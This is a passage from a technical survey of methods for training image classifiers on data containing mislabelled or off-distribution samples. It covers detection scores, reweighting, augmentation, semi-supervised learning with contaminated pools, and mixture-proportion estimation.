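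Such a filter works only if the shifted samples stand out. If 10% of a class lies $10\sigma$ away from the rest, the variance in that direction rises from $\sigma^2$ to $10\sigma^2$. If the shift is only $\sigma$, it rises to $1.09\sigma^2$. In a class with 10,000 samples and 100 features, the largest variance in any direction is about $1.2\sigma^2$ by chance alone, which would hide the shift.

### How many wrong labels do they find?

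Pickler and colleagues compared these scores by using each one to flag as many samples as there were wrong labels, so a perfect score would find them all. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels each score missed.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% random errors | CIFAR-10N, 9% human errors | Clothing1M, 38% web errors | Food-101N, 19% web errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in the last pass | 9.0 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
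| Average loss over all passes | 7.5 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Passes until the network agrees with the label | 19.2 | 47.1 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
| Confident learning, cross-validated, by class | 9.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| Margin of the average probabilities | 7.2 | 23.4 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Guessing | 80.0 | 91.0 | 61.7 | 81.5 |

All the scores are far better than guessing, and scores averaged over training do better than the final loss. Confident learning is at a disadvantage here because it normally chooses how many samples to flag. But the margin score still missed fewer errors when the researchers used confident learning's number for both methods. They also found no consistent advantage in cross-validation, although confident learning traditionally relies on it.

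The results are much worse for real errors than for random ones. People and search engines confuse classes that resemble each other, so a network is likely to make the same mistakes. On Clothing1M, a million product photographs with labels taken from the surrounding web text, deleting the samples flagged by the best score would leave about 18% of the remaining labels wrong and remove about 18% of the correctly labelled photographs. To flag the right number, the team would also have to know that 38% of the labels were wrong.

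A team that doesn't know how many samples are shifted can use a mixture model to set how many to flag, but the result can be poor. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined three signals: disagreement with neighbouring images, distance from the centre of a cluster, and difficulty during training. They corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, mostly with wrong labels, and sorted the images into two, three or four groups by risk. Their method flagged 10% of the clean images with two groups, 30% with three and 33% with four. Even with two groups, two of every three flagged images were clean, and many of these were flagged because they were hard to learn.

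When the researchers made every version remove the same number of images, all the versions had nearly the same precision. Using more groups had therefore changed how many images the program removed but not how well it ranked them. The researchers also used the true corruption records to decide which group to keep, and a team without those records would have to guess.

Large pre-trained networks do not solve the problem automatically either. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on the fixed features of DINOv2, a large network that learned from images without labels. The loss distributions of clean and mislabelled samples overlapped by 53% to 61%. If the two groups were equally large, the best rule based on loss alone would still sort about 70% of the samples correctly at an overlap of 61%, so the paper is too pessimistic in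 treating 61% of samples as inseparable by loss.

### Finding shifted inputs

Images that belong to none of the classes need a different signal. A network may predict the true class of a mislabelled cat with high confidence, but a chair in a collection of dogs has no correct class to predict. Albert and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They gave 20% of the images wrong labels and replaced another 20% with ImageNet pictures from outside the classes. They used AUC to measure how well each score found each type of image. Loss had an AUC of 0.87 for the mislabelled images but only 0.81 for the outside ones.

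Their own score first averages the network's predicted probabilities with the recorded label, which counts as a probability of 1 for one class. If $q_c$ is the resulting probability of class $c$, the score is

$$-\ln\sum_c q_c^2$$

The score is 0 if the network confidently predicts the given label, 0.69 if it confidently predicts another class, and about 1.36 if it spreads its prediction evenly over 100 classes. High values therefore indicate images that the network cannot assign to any class. Using this score raised the AUC for outside images to 0.92, while the AUC for mislabelled ones fell slightly to 0.85.

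Albert and colleagues then corrected the labels of images that seemed only mislabelled and trained the network to be uncertain about those that seemed out-of-distribution. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 68.1% with label correction alone and 70.5% with both steps. Identifying shifted samples therefore lowered the target error, even without a record of where they came from. However, the shifted images came from many unrelated classes, which helps the method. If they all showed ships labelled "bird", the network could become confident about them too.

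*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent test on real data because it measures off-topic images separately from wrong labels. Medical crowd workers checked 16,577 photographs from online atlases of skin disease. They found 5,346 clearly wrong diagnoses (32%) and 613 off-topic images (4%), such as diagrams, laboratory equipment and pictures too blurred to use.

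| Problem | Best overall ranking (AUC) | Problems among the 100 most suspicious images | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic images | 0.77 | 52 | 4 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 0.58 | At most 35 | 32 |

Classical outlier detectors ranked the off-topic images best overall. SelfClean, a method based on features learned without labels, did best among the top 100, which matter more to a team that checks images by hand. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.48 for detecting wrong diagnoses, slightly worse than guessing.

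Part of this failure may come from the reference labels. Specialists and crowd workers agreed on 96% of the images they both checked for off-topic content, but on only 67% of those they both checked for wrong diagnoses. Results also depend on how a team runs a detector. In Gröger and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10N, SelfClean had an AUC of 0.61 for detecting wrong labels, while Pickler and colleagues found more than three quarters of the errors in the same dataset with the best score in their comparison.

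Detectors designed for use after deployment cannot easily be used to find shifted samples during training. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 of them on classifiers trained with unreliable labels. The detectors had trouble telling shifted images from target images that the classifier got wrong. A team that used them to filter its training set would therefore delete its hardest valid samples.

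Better detection doesn't guarantee a better classifier. *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* (2024) trained networks only on the web images that a detector classified as clean. A new detector identified noisy images more accurately than existing detectors, but the resulting classifier was less accurate. The few clean images it wrongly rejected may have been especially useful for learning, which overall detection scores don't reflect because they count every such mistake equally.

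### Guessing groups and giving them more weight

Some methods use the same signals for the opposite purpose. Like UMIX, they give more weight to the samples that a network gets wrong.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed the simplest version in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary network for a limited number of passes, list the training samples it mislabels, and train a second network with those samples weighted more heavily. Across four tasks, this closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that is given every training sample's group.

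Environment inference (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*) also starts with an ordinary network. It then searches for a way to split the data into groups so that the relation between the network's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between groups. A second model is trained to do well in all the groups. Lin and colleagues' digit example showed that such a search can mistake the stable feature for the unstable one.

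Both methods have settings that a team must choose, such as how long to train the first network. Teams usually choose them by comparing worst-group accuracy on validation data with known group labels, so the methods still need group labels, though not for training. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this need in *Discovering environments with XRM*. XRM trains two networks on random halves of the data. When one network makes a confident mistake on an example from the other's half, that mistake becomes the example's training label. This makes both networks rely more on misleading features. XRM then uses their remaining mistakes to divide the training and validation data into groups. Pezeshki and colleagues report results as good as those with human group labels.

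XRM still doesn't identify which group is the target. That matters because models with higher accuracy on mixed validation data can have lower accuracy elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with many wrong labels and a misleading link between region and class. Among the networks that fitted all their training labels, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to do worse on the test distribution. The two accuracies were positively correlated when the networks did not fit every label, for instance because the researchers stopped training early. The test distribution was not part of the training data, so the result is only a warning for a team whose target is part of the mixture.

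Raising the weight of high-loss samples can also amplify the shifted ones, as it can with UMIX. In the hospital's own data, doubling the weight of the 20 healthy patients with a reading of 150 makes them count as 40 against 60 ill patients, so the model still correctly predicts illness. When the second clinic's 20 healthy patients are included and their weight is also doubled, the healthy patients count as 80. The model then predicts health, even though 75% of the hospital's patients with that reading are ill.

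Distributionally robust optimisation concentrates on the part of the data with the highest loss, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that outliers made it inaccurate and unstable. Their method, *DORO*, therefore sets aside a small fraction of samples with the very highest loss at each step and concentrates on the highest-loss samples that remain. The paper reports better and more stable results on large datasets.

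In the hospital example, setting aside the 20 records with the highest loss leaves 20 healthy and 60 ill patients, the correct proportions. Doubling the weight of the remaining healthy patients is then safe. But if the clinic had added 80 patients, setting aside the 80 records with the highest loss would remove all 60 ill patients and only 20 healthy ones. DORO therefore needs a good estimate of the contamination fraction and shifted samples that have higher loss than the rare valid ones.

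### One augmentation for finding, another for learning

Augmentation that treats every sample alike has so far left much of the harm in place. Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021) combined augmentation with detection in *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels* and obtained a far better result. They built on DivideMix, which uses images both to decide which samples to trust, by calculating losses and guessing labels, and to update the networks' parameters.

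Strong augmentation can help a network learn but make mislabelled images harder to detect. When the researchers distorted more of the images early in training, clean images tended to have higher losses and mislabelled ones lower losses, so the two humps moved closer together. They therefore used weak augmentation (random crops and flips) to detect mislabelled images and trained the network with strong augmentation, which adds operations such as rotation, shearing and colour inversion. The table gives the highest test accuracy reached during training, in percent.

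| Detection | Learning | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak, same copies | 96.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 31.5 |
| Strong | Strong, same copies | 96.5 | 70.5 | 79.9 | 40.5 |
| Weak | Weak, new copies | 96.3 | 36.1 | 78.9 | 30.3 |
| Strong | Strong, new copies | 96.5 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 38.9 |
| Weak | Strong, new copies | 96.3 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 41.2 |

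At 20% noise, the recipes differ little on CIFAR-10, and strong augmentation for both purposes is slightly better than the split on both datasets. At 90%, the split is clearly best on CIFAR-10. Raising the noise from 20% to 90% lowers accuracy by about 20 points with the original weak recipe but by only 4.5 points with the split. Because the split helps much more when the data are worse, it reduces the harm done by the noise and not just the error.

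The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise is uncertain. Two recipes that both use weak augmentation throughout differ by 40 points there, and the paper's table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Training seems fragile at this noise level, so luck may account for some of the difference.

The timing of strong augmentation also mattered. DivideMix begins with a warm-up, in which the networks train on all the labels before any sorting. Strong augmentation during the warm-up reduced accuracy at 90% noise from 91.9% to 35.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.2% to 17.3% on CIFAR-100. At 50% noise, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped slightly on CIFAR-100.

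The benefit was much smaller on real errors. On Clothing1M, the split recipe reached 75.1% with a strong warm-up and 74.7% with a weak one, compared with 74.8% for the original DivideMix. The benefit also varied across other detection methods. At 20% noise on CIFAR-100, the recipe raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.0% for a method that models losses with one network, but lowered it from 26.2% to 25.6% for a version of co-teaching.

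Later methods also process images differently for modelling losses than for learning. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2021) uses basic augmentation to model losses and guess labels and strong augmentation to learn, and cites Nishi and colleagues for the idea. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) models losses without distorting the images, using either unaltered images or central crops.

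This is the clearest evidence that augmentation and identification work better together, and it agrees with De Silva and colleagues' result for augmentation with a weighted objective. But the mislabelled images in the CIFAR tests belonged to the target classes, so DivideMix could guess their correct labels and learn from them. It cannot do this for an image outside the target classes, such as a ship when the only labels are "bird" and "cat".

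### What a trusted sample adds

With a trusted sample, a program can ask whether learning from a training sample also helps on the target. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) do this at every training step in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on training sample $i$, and $g_T$ the average gradient on the trusted sample. The training sample's weight is proportional to

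$$\max\big(0,\;g_i^\top g_T\big)$$

A sample gets weight only if the update that lowers its own loss would also lower the loss on the trusted sample.

In the hospital example, suppose 75% of the trusted patients with a reading of 150 are ill. When the model predicts less than 75%, only ill patients get weight, which raises the prediction. When it predicts more, only healthy patients get weight, which lowers it. The prediction settles near the correct 75%, even though the program never identifies which healthy records came from the second clinic.

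In one of their main CIFAR tests, Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the training labels at random and used 1,000 verified images, but they found little further benefit beyond about 100. We should not treat that number as a general rule, because random errors affect all kinds of images alike. A trusted sample must also include the rare cases that matter. In the hospital example, there is about a 95% chance that most of nine trusted patients with a reading of 150 would be ill. But if only 1% of patients have that reading, the hospital would have to verify about 900 patients to find those nine.

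Influence-based selection asks a similar question after training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the loss on chosen test samples would change if one training sample had slightly more weight:

$$-\,g_T^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and accounts for how the model would readjust. A positive value means the sample harms performance on the trusted data, so the team can remove it and retrain. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the approximation is less reliable for deep networks.

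Influence measures whether a sample is harmful, not where it came from. If the second clinic had added 80 healthy patients, all 100 healthy records would appear equally harmful, including the 20 from elsewhere. Removing them all at once would leave a model that predicts illness with certainty, so the hospital should remove a few at a time and recalculate influence after each removal.

Influence-based selection needs at least enough trusted samples to determine the direction of the bias, so no fixed number is enough in every case. In the threshold example with equal numbers of target and shifted samples, this again takes about 16 when $\Delta=\sigma$ and about 625 when $\Delta=0.16\sigma$.

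*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) assumes much less about the shifted samples. Only a fraction $a$ of the data, possibly far less than half, has to come from the target, and the rest can be anything. The paper's algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be approximately right. A list is unavoidable when target samples are a minority, because the rest could form several groups that each look like a plausible target. One can then use a small set of trusted samples to choose an answer from the list.

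The number of trusted samples needed for that choice grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With 100 target samples and 2,000 shifted ones, $a$ is about 5%, so a list might contain around 21 classifiers. By a standard worst-case bound, about 1,350 trusted samples are enough to choose one whose error is within 10 percentage points of the best on the list, with 95% confidence. Doubling the list would add about 140. Far fewer may be enough in practice. However, the guarantees for producing the list require conditions that deep networks don't generally meet.

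A team that can check only a few samples must also decide which ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) compares two ways to use 50 checks on a contaminated reference set. One checks the most suspicious samples and removes the outliers, and the other checks a random selection and keeps only the valid samples. In a collection like CleanPatrick, 50 random checks would find about two off-topic images and leave 48 trusted ones, whereas about half of the 100 images that SelfClean ranked most suspicious were off-topic. Checking suspicious images therefore cleans the data faster, but the valid images it finds are atypical, so they would make a poor trusted sample for setting weights.

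## What can be learned from an unlabelled pool that mixes target and shifted inputs?

Labels are often harder to get than inputs. In *Fix-A-Step*, Huang, Sidhom and colleagues (2022) had 353,500 unlabelled ultrasound images of the heart but labels for images from only 56 scanning sessions, because a trained clinician may need minutes to label each image. Many teams similarly have a small labelled sample from the target distribution and a large unlabelled pool, collected for convenience, in which an unknown fraction of the inputs is shifted. Semi-supervised learning uses both to try to get a lower target error than the labelled sample alone would give.

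Such a team knows more than one with a single mixed training set. It knows that the labelled samples come from the target, and it can give the two collections separate terms in the training loss:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in L}\ell\big(h(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in U}\ell_U(x;h)$$

Here $L$ is the labelled sample, $U$ is the pool, and $\lambda$ sets the pool's influence. The pool has no labels, so any wrong label on a pool input comes from the training method.

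### How a shifted input gets a confident wrong label

In pseudo-labelling, the network predicts a label for each unlabelled input, and training treats the prediction as correct if its probability exceeds a threshold. Consistency training, like *AugMix*, penalizes predictions that differ between altered copies of one input. FixMatch, a widely used method, combines the two. It makes a weakly altered copy of each image, for example by flipping it, and a strongly altered copy. If the network gives some class a probability of at least 0.95 on the weak copy, FixMatch trains the network to predict that class for the strong copy.

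This works well for target inputs. The weak copy is easy to recognise, so its pseudo-label is usually right, and the network learns to recognise harder versions of the same object. But suppose the task is to tell six kinds of animal apart and the pool contains a truck. The six probabilities must add up to 1, so none of the probability can go to "none of these". If the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.96, it will train on distorted pictures of the truck labelled "horse". That makes it more confident that similar trucks are horses, so more of them pass the threshold. Augmentation makes this worse by attaching the wrong label to many versions of the truck.

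Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested how shifted inputs in the unlabelled pool affect accuracy. They trained networks to recognise the six animals in CIFAR-10 from 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled pool always contained four classes, which were all animals at first, and the researchers replaced them with vehicles one class at a time. Every method they tried became less accurate, and with enough vehicles in the pool, some did worse than a network trained on the labelled images alone. The researchers didn't adjust the training settings for each pool, and they note that doing so might narrow the gap.

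The comparison with using no pool at all proves that the vehicles did harm, at least for the settings used. A falling accuracy curve doesn't prove this, because each step in this experiment removes useful animals as well as adding vehicles.

Oliver and colleagues also found that a clean unlabelled pool can help less than labelled data from another dataset. With 4,000 labelled images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, their best semi-supervised method had an error of 13.1%. Pre-training on ImageNet and then training on the same 4,000 images gave an error of 12.1%, or 12.9% after they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10.

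### Removing suspected inputs

Most later methods try to detect the shifted inputs and limit their influence. *OpenMatch* (2021) extends FixMatch with a yes-or-no classifier for each class, so all six animal classifiers can reject a truck. FixMatch then learns from the remaining inputs. According to the paper, the method has difficulty with outliers that look like target inputs.

*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reviews the methods that followed. IOMatch (2023) puts all the unknown classes into one additional class, and SCOMatch (2024) builds such a class from the outliers it can identify most reliably. CaliMatch (2025) corrects overconfidence in both the classifier and the outlier detector, which addresses errors like the truck scored as 96% likely to be a horse. According to the review, these methods assume that the classes are equally common and perform poorly when the pool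 is imbalanced. This is a serious weakness because a team that collects a pool for convenience doesn't control its class proportions.

Detection is also harder when labels are scarce, because many different classifiers fit the labelled sample equally well. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several of these different classifiers and treats their disagreement on an input as a sign that it is an outlier. For example, two classifiers that both fit the labelled animals may agree about a new horse but disagree about a truck.

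A shifted input can sometimes get a correct label at a coarser level. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) arranges the classes in a tree, so a bird of an unknown species can be labelled "bird" instead of being given the name of the wrong species. The method also limits overconfident pseudo-labels. On iNaturalist19, a benchmark of species photographs, it matched a fully supervised version with only 20 labelled images per class. This approach suits pools whose shifted inputs belong somewhere in the tree, which wouldn't be true of a truck in a pool of birds.

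Strong augmentation may also weaken the detector. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 outlier detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet. Among the versions at least as accurate as the standard one, higher accuracy went with slightly worse detection on average (correlation −0.08). Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, made the detectors' scores for target and shifted inputs overlap more. These networks learned from fully labelled data, so the result is only indirect evidence about semi-supervised filters. But it fits Nishi and colleagues' finding that weak augmentation is better for detecting mislabelled images and strong augmentation is better for learning.

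### Fix-A-Step uses the whole pool

Huang and colleagues argue that shifted inputs may be useful and that teams should stop trying to remove them. Their method, Fix-A-Step, works with any semi-supervised method that has the two-part loss above. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program makes two weakly altered copies of every unlabelled image in the batch. It averages the network's predictions for the two copies and sharpens the average into a pseudo-label.
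2. It uses mixup to blend each labelled image with a random partner from the labelled images or the altered copies. The labelled image's weight is random but never below one half.
3. It computes the gradient $g_L$ of the loss on the blended labelled images and the gradient $g_U$ of the loss on the unlabelled ones.
4. It updates the network's parameters $w$ with step size $\eta$:

$$w\leftarrow\begin{cases}w-\eta\,(g_L+\lambda g_U) & \text{if } g_L^\top g_U>0\\ w-\eta\,g_L & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

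The condition checks whether the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. If they aren't, the program ignores the unlabelled loss for that step. For a very small step, the labelled loss changes in proportion to $-(\|g_L\|^2+\lambda g_L^\top g_U)$ when the unlabelled loss is included and $-\|g_L\|^2$ when it is ignored. Both are negative unless $g_L$ is zero, so each update moves in a direction that lowers the labelled loss on the current batch.

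This doesn't guarantee a lower target error. A step that is too large can still raise the loss, one batch may not represent the whole labelled sample, and a network can fit a few hundred labelled images perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. The rule also accepts or rejects the unlabelled batch as a whole, whereas Ren and colleagues' reweighting method, which compares gradients with those of a trusted sample too, weights each training sample separately.

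Huang and colleagues repeated the six-animal test with 400 labelled images per class. The table gives FixMatch's percentage accuracy with and without the two parts of Fix-A-Step.

| Vehicle classes in the pool | FixMatch | With blending | With the gradient rule | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| 1 of 4 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| 2 of 4 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
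| 3 of 4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| 4 of 4 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 82.7 |

OpenMatch, which also builds on FixMatch, reached 85.5% accuracy with one vehicle class in the pool and 79.6% with three. With three, it was less accurate than FixMatch without any filter. Huang and colleagues ran OpenMatch themselves as a competitor to their own method, so other implementations might do better.

Fix-A-Step also did well on the ultrasound images, where the shift was real. The task was to recognise four standard views of the heart, but the pool also contained other views. The patients differed too, as about half of those in the labelled set had a severe valve disease, compared with less than 10% of the general population. Two older methods with Fix-A-Step reached a balanced accuracy of 95.4% and 95.5%, compared with 94.1% for OpenMatch, averaged over three splits of the data. Balanced accuracy weights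 all four views equally. Fix-A-Step also improved results on images from a French hospital. But when the researchers adjusted the brightness of those images to match the American ones, the improvement became negligible for two of the three methods they tested.

### Is Fix-A-Step an exception?

Fix-A-Step never identifies shifted inputs, so it seems to contradict the claim that augmentation needs them to be identified. Augmentation passes the earlier test for reducing harm, and not just error, if it helps more on contaminated data than on clean data. Blending passes this test for FixMatch, adding nothing when the pool contains only animals and three points when it contains only vehicles.

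The evidence is weaker across all five methods for which Huang and colleagues report these figures. Replacing all the animals in the pool with vehicles lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points without Fix-A-Step, 4.5 with blending alone, 4.6 with the gradient rule alone and 3.7 with both. Fix-A-Step therefore removed about a quarter of the decline. It could not have removed the whole decline, because part of it comes from losing the unlabelled animals. For two of the five methods, blending alone made the decline slightly larger. Each figure comes from a single split of the data, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

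Huang and colleagues also claim that keeping the vehicles is better than filtering them out perfectly. When they used the true labels to remove every vehicle from the pool, the standard methods did worse than Fix-A-Step did with the vehicles included. This comparison favours Fix-A-Step, which also had the blending and the gradient rule. MixMatch, an older method that already blends images, provides a fairer comparison, and it was also more accurate with the vehicles than without them. But once more than one of the four classes was a vehicle, a network trained on the labelled images alone did at least as well as MixMatch.

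The vehicle images may have helped MixMatch simply by making the pool less imbalanced, a possibility Huang and colleagues mention. When three of the four classes are vehicles, removing them leaves only horses, which could make the network predict "horse" too often. Running Fix-A-Step itself on balanced pools with and without vehicles would be a better test.

Fix-A-Step also depends on knowing where some samples came from. Its blending rule favours the labelled image, which supplies about 82% of each blend on average at the setting Huang and colleagues used. The pool therefore supplies at most about 18% of the content in the labelled loss, however contaminated it is. Ordinary mixup on a mixed training set does not reduce the shifted samples' share. The gradient rule works only if $g_L$ points towards lower target error. If the labelled set contained thousands of ships labelled "bird", the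 rule would protect the network's fit to those wrong labels.

Fix-A-Step shows that a team with a labelled sample from the target can use a contaminated unlabelled pool without sorting it. It is not an exception for the training sets that De Silva and colleagues studied, where the shifted samples have labels and nobody can separate them from the target.

### Estimating how much of the pool is shifted

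Neither filtering nor Fix-A-Step requires an estimate of the contamination fraction, but a team may want one before deciding whether to use a pool at all. Positive-unlabelled learning can provide it. The method needs a sample of "positive" inputs, which here are known target inputs, and an unlabelled mixture. If a fraction $a$ of the pool comes from the target distribution $P_t$ and the rest from $P_o$, the pool's distribution is

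$$P_U=a\,P_t+(1-a)\,P_o$$

One way to estimate $a$ is best-bin estimation, which *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes and uses. A classifier first gives every input a score, with higher scores for inputs that look more like the target. Let $q_U(c)$, $q_t(c)$ and $q_o(c)$ be the fractions of pool, target and shifted inputs that score at least $c$. Dividing the mixture equation by $q_t(c)$ gives

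$$\frac{q_U(c)}{q_t(c)}=a+(1-a)\,\frac{q_o(c)}{q_t(c)}$$

The ratio on the left is measurable, and apart from sampling error it is never below $a$. The estimate is its smallest value over all cut-offs $c$. Consider an invented pool of 10,000 images:

| Cut-off | Known target images at or above it | Pool images at or above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 56% | 0.70 |
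| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The smallest ratio is 0.60, so at most about 6,000 of the images come from the target. This upper limit is the actual number if no shifted image scores 0.9 or more. If 10% of the shifted images score that high, only half of the pool comes from the target, since $0.5\times50\%+0.5\times10\%=30\%$.

The share of target inputs in the pool can therefore be identified only if some kind of input occurs in the target and never, or almost never, among the shifted inputs. Otherwise, different mixtures can produce the same pool. Suppose half of the pool is shifted, but a fifth of those shifted inputs follow the target distribution exactly. The pool then looks the same as one with 60% target inputs and 40% clearly different ones. This ambiguity matters less for training on unlabelled inputs than it did for the hospital's blood-pressure records, because an unlabelled input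 that follows the target distribution is as useful as a real target input and has no label that could conflict.

Once the team has an estimate of $a$, it can measure the error of a filter without identifying any shifted inputs. A filter makes two kinds of mistake, rejecting target inputs and accepting shifted ones. The team can't measure the second kind directly, but it can subtract the accepted target inputs from everything the filter accepts:

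$$R=a\,P_t(\text{reject})+\big[P_U(\text{accept})-a\,P_t(\text{accept})\big]$$

This estimate is unbiased if $a$ is correct. In the example, with $a=0.6$, a filter that accepts every image scoring at least 0.5 wrongly rejects 20% of the target images, which is $0.6\times20\%=12\%$ of the pool. It accepts 56% of the pool, of which target images account for $0.6\times80\%=48\%$ of the pool, so the shifted images it wrongly accepts make up the other 8%. Its total error is $12\%+8\%=20\%$.

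The same formula can train the filter, with a smooth loss in place of the counts. But the subtraction can make the second term negative, which is impossible for an error rate. If the team wrongly believes that $a=0.75$, the term becomes −4%. A flexible network can also push it below zero by overfitting, even if $a$ is correct. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes a standard remedy called nnPU, which uses a non-negative estimate of the risk to reduce overfitting.

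In practice, the hardest assumption to meet may be that the known target inputs are typical of the target inputs in the pool. The ultrasound data violate it because half of the patients in the labelled set have severe valve disease. A filter trained on that set could mistake healthy hearts for shifted inputs.

*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) points out that some methods assume the share of target inputs in the pool is known, while others rely on an identification condition that their algorithms never enforce. It proves that the share is identifiable within a flexible model of how the two densities differ. This result requires the model to be correct, but it doesn't require a region free of shifted inputs.

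A team with no known target inputs may still have two pools with different contamination fractions. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies how to estimate both fractions and shows that knowing them is enough to recover the two underlying distributions. For example, if one folder is 80% photographs and 20% drawings, and another is 30% photographs and 70% drawings, the distribution of photographs is 1.4 times the first folder's distribution minus 0.4 times the second's. The drawings cancel because $1.4\times20\%=0.4\times70\%$. The team then only has to know which folder has more photographs and doesn't need to label individual files.

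### Training a detector on the mixture

A network can also learn to recognise shifted inputs from a contaminated pool. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduces WOODS, a method that trains a network to classify target inputs and to accept or reject each input. The network learns to reject as much of the pool as possible while rejecting at most a set fraction of the labelled target inputs, such as 5%, and keeping its classification loss below a limit.

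The constraint on target inputs is what makes this work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the contamination fraction of the pool. If the network accepts 95% of target inputs and $\varepsilon=10\%$, it accepts

$$0.9\times95\%+0.1\times P_o(\text{accept})$$

of the pool. The first part is fixed at 85.5%, so the network can reject more of the pool only by rejecting more shifted inputs.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee for two-class tasks. With high probability, the detector's loss on shifted inputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a constant times

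$$\frac{e_n+e_m}{\varepsilon}$$

where $e_n$ and $e_m$ are sampling errors for the labelled set and the pool. When 5% of the pool is shifted, sampling errors therefore count 20 times over. The proof assumes that the pool's target inputs follow the same distribution as the labelled ones, that training solves the constrained problem, and that the networks are simple enough for the sampling errors to shrink as the data grow. The researchers acknowledge that deep networks generally fail the last condition and argue that their training procedure limits the network's flexibility.

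The tests of WOODS used CIFAR-100 as the target and pools in which 10% of the images came from another dataset. The measure was the share of shifted images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of target images, so lower is better. WOODS accepted 11.5% on average over five datasets, and a variant with a separate detection layer accepted 7.8%. Treating the whole pool as shifted, which is the simplest approach, gave 18.9%.

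These pools were easier than most real ones, because all the shifted images in each came from one dataset, such as house numbers or textures. When the researchers instead drew the shifted images from 300,000 varied web images, WOODS accepted 55.5% of new images from that source and an average of 54.3% from the five original datasets, which were no longer in the pool. In a later comparison, ASH, a method that prunes a trained network's internal signals and needs no pool, accepted an average of 42.8% from the same five datasets, although its network was trained on twice as many labelled images.

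### Separating first, then learning

That later comparison comes from Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, who first pick out likely shifted inputs and then train a detector on them. They begin with a classifier trained on the labelled target samples and calculate its average gradient $\bar g$ on those samples. For each pool input $x_i$, they calculate the gradient $g_i$ using the classifier's own prediction as the label. They then find the direction $v$ along which the differences $g_i-\bar g$ are largest overall, and give each input the score

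$$\tau_i=\big[(g_i-\bar g)^\top v\big]^2$$

Inputs that score above a threshold become candidate outliers. The team can set the threshold so that about 95% of the labelled target samples score below it. The team then trains a second classifier to distinguish the labelled target samples from the candidates. The first stage resembles *Sever*, but uses the labelled target samples as a clean reference.

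Du and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of sorting error. With enough data, few target inputs are flagged wrongly if some classifier in the chosen class has a very low loss on the target. Few shifted inputs escape if the average gradients of the pool and the target differ by at least

$$2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1R^*}+1.011\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest achievable target loss and $\beta_1$ describes how sharply gradients can change. The final detector's error then approaches that of the best detector in its class.

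This condition is harder to meet when shifted inputs are rare, because the pool's average gradient differs from the target's by only $\varepsilon$ times the difference between shifted and target inputs. Even with $R^*=0$, the difference between shifted and target inputs must be at least $1.011/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 3.2 when 10% of the pool is shifted and 10 when 1% is. Du and colleagues report that the condition held in their experiments. The theorem also requires the number of labelled samples to grow with the number of parameters, so it gives no useful numerical guarantee for a large network trained on a small labelled set.

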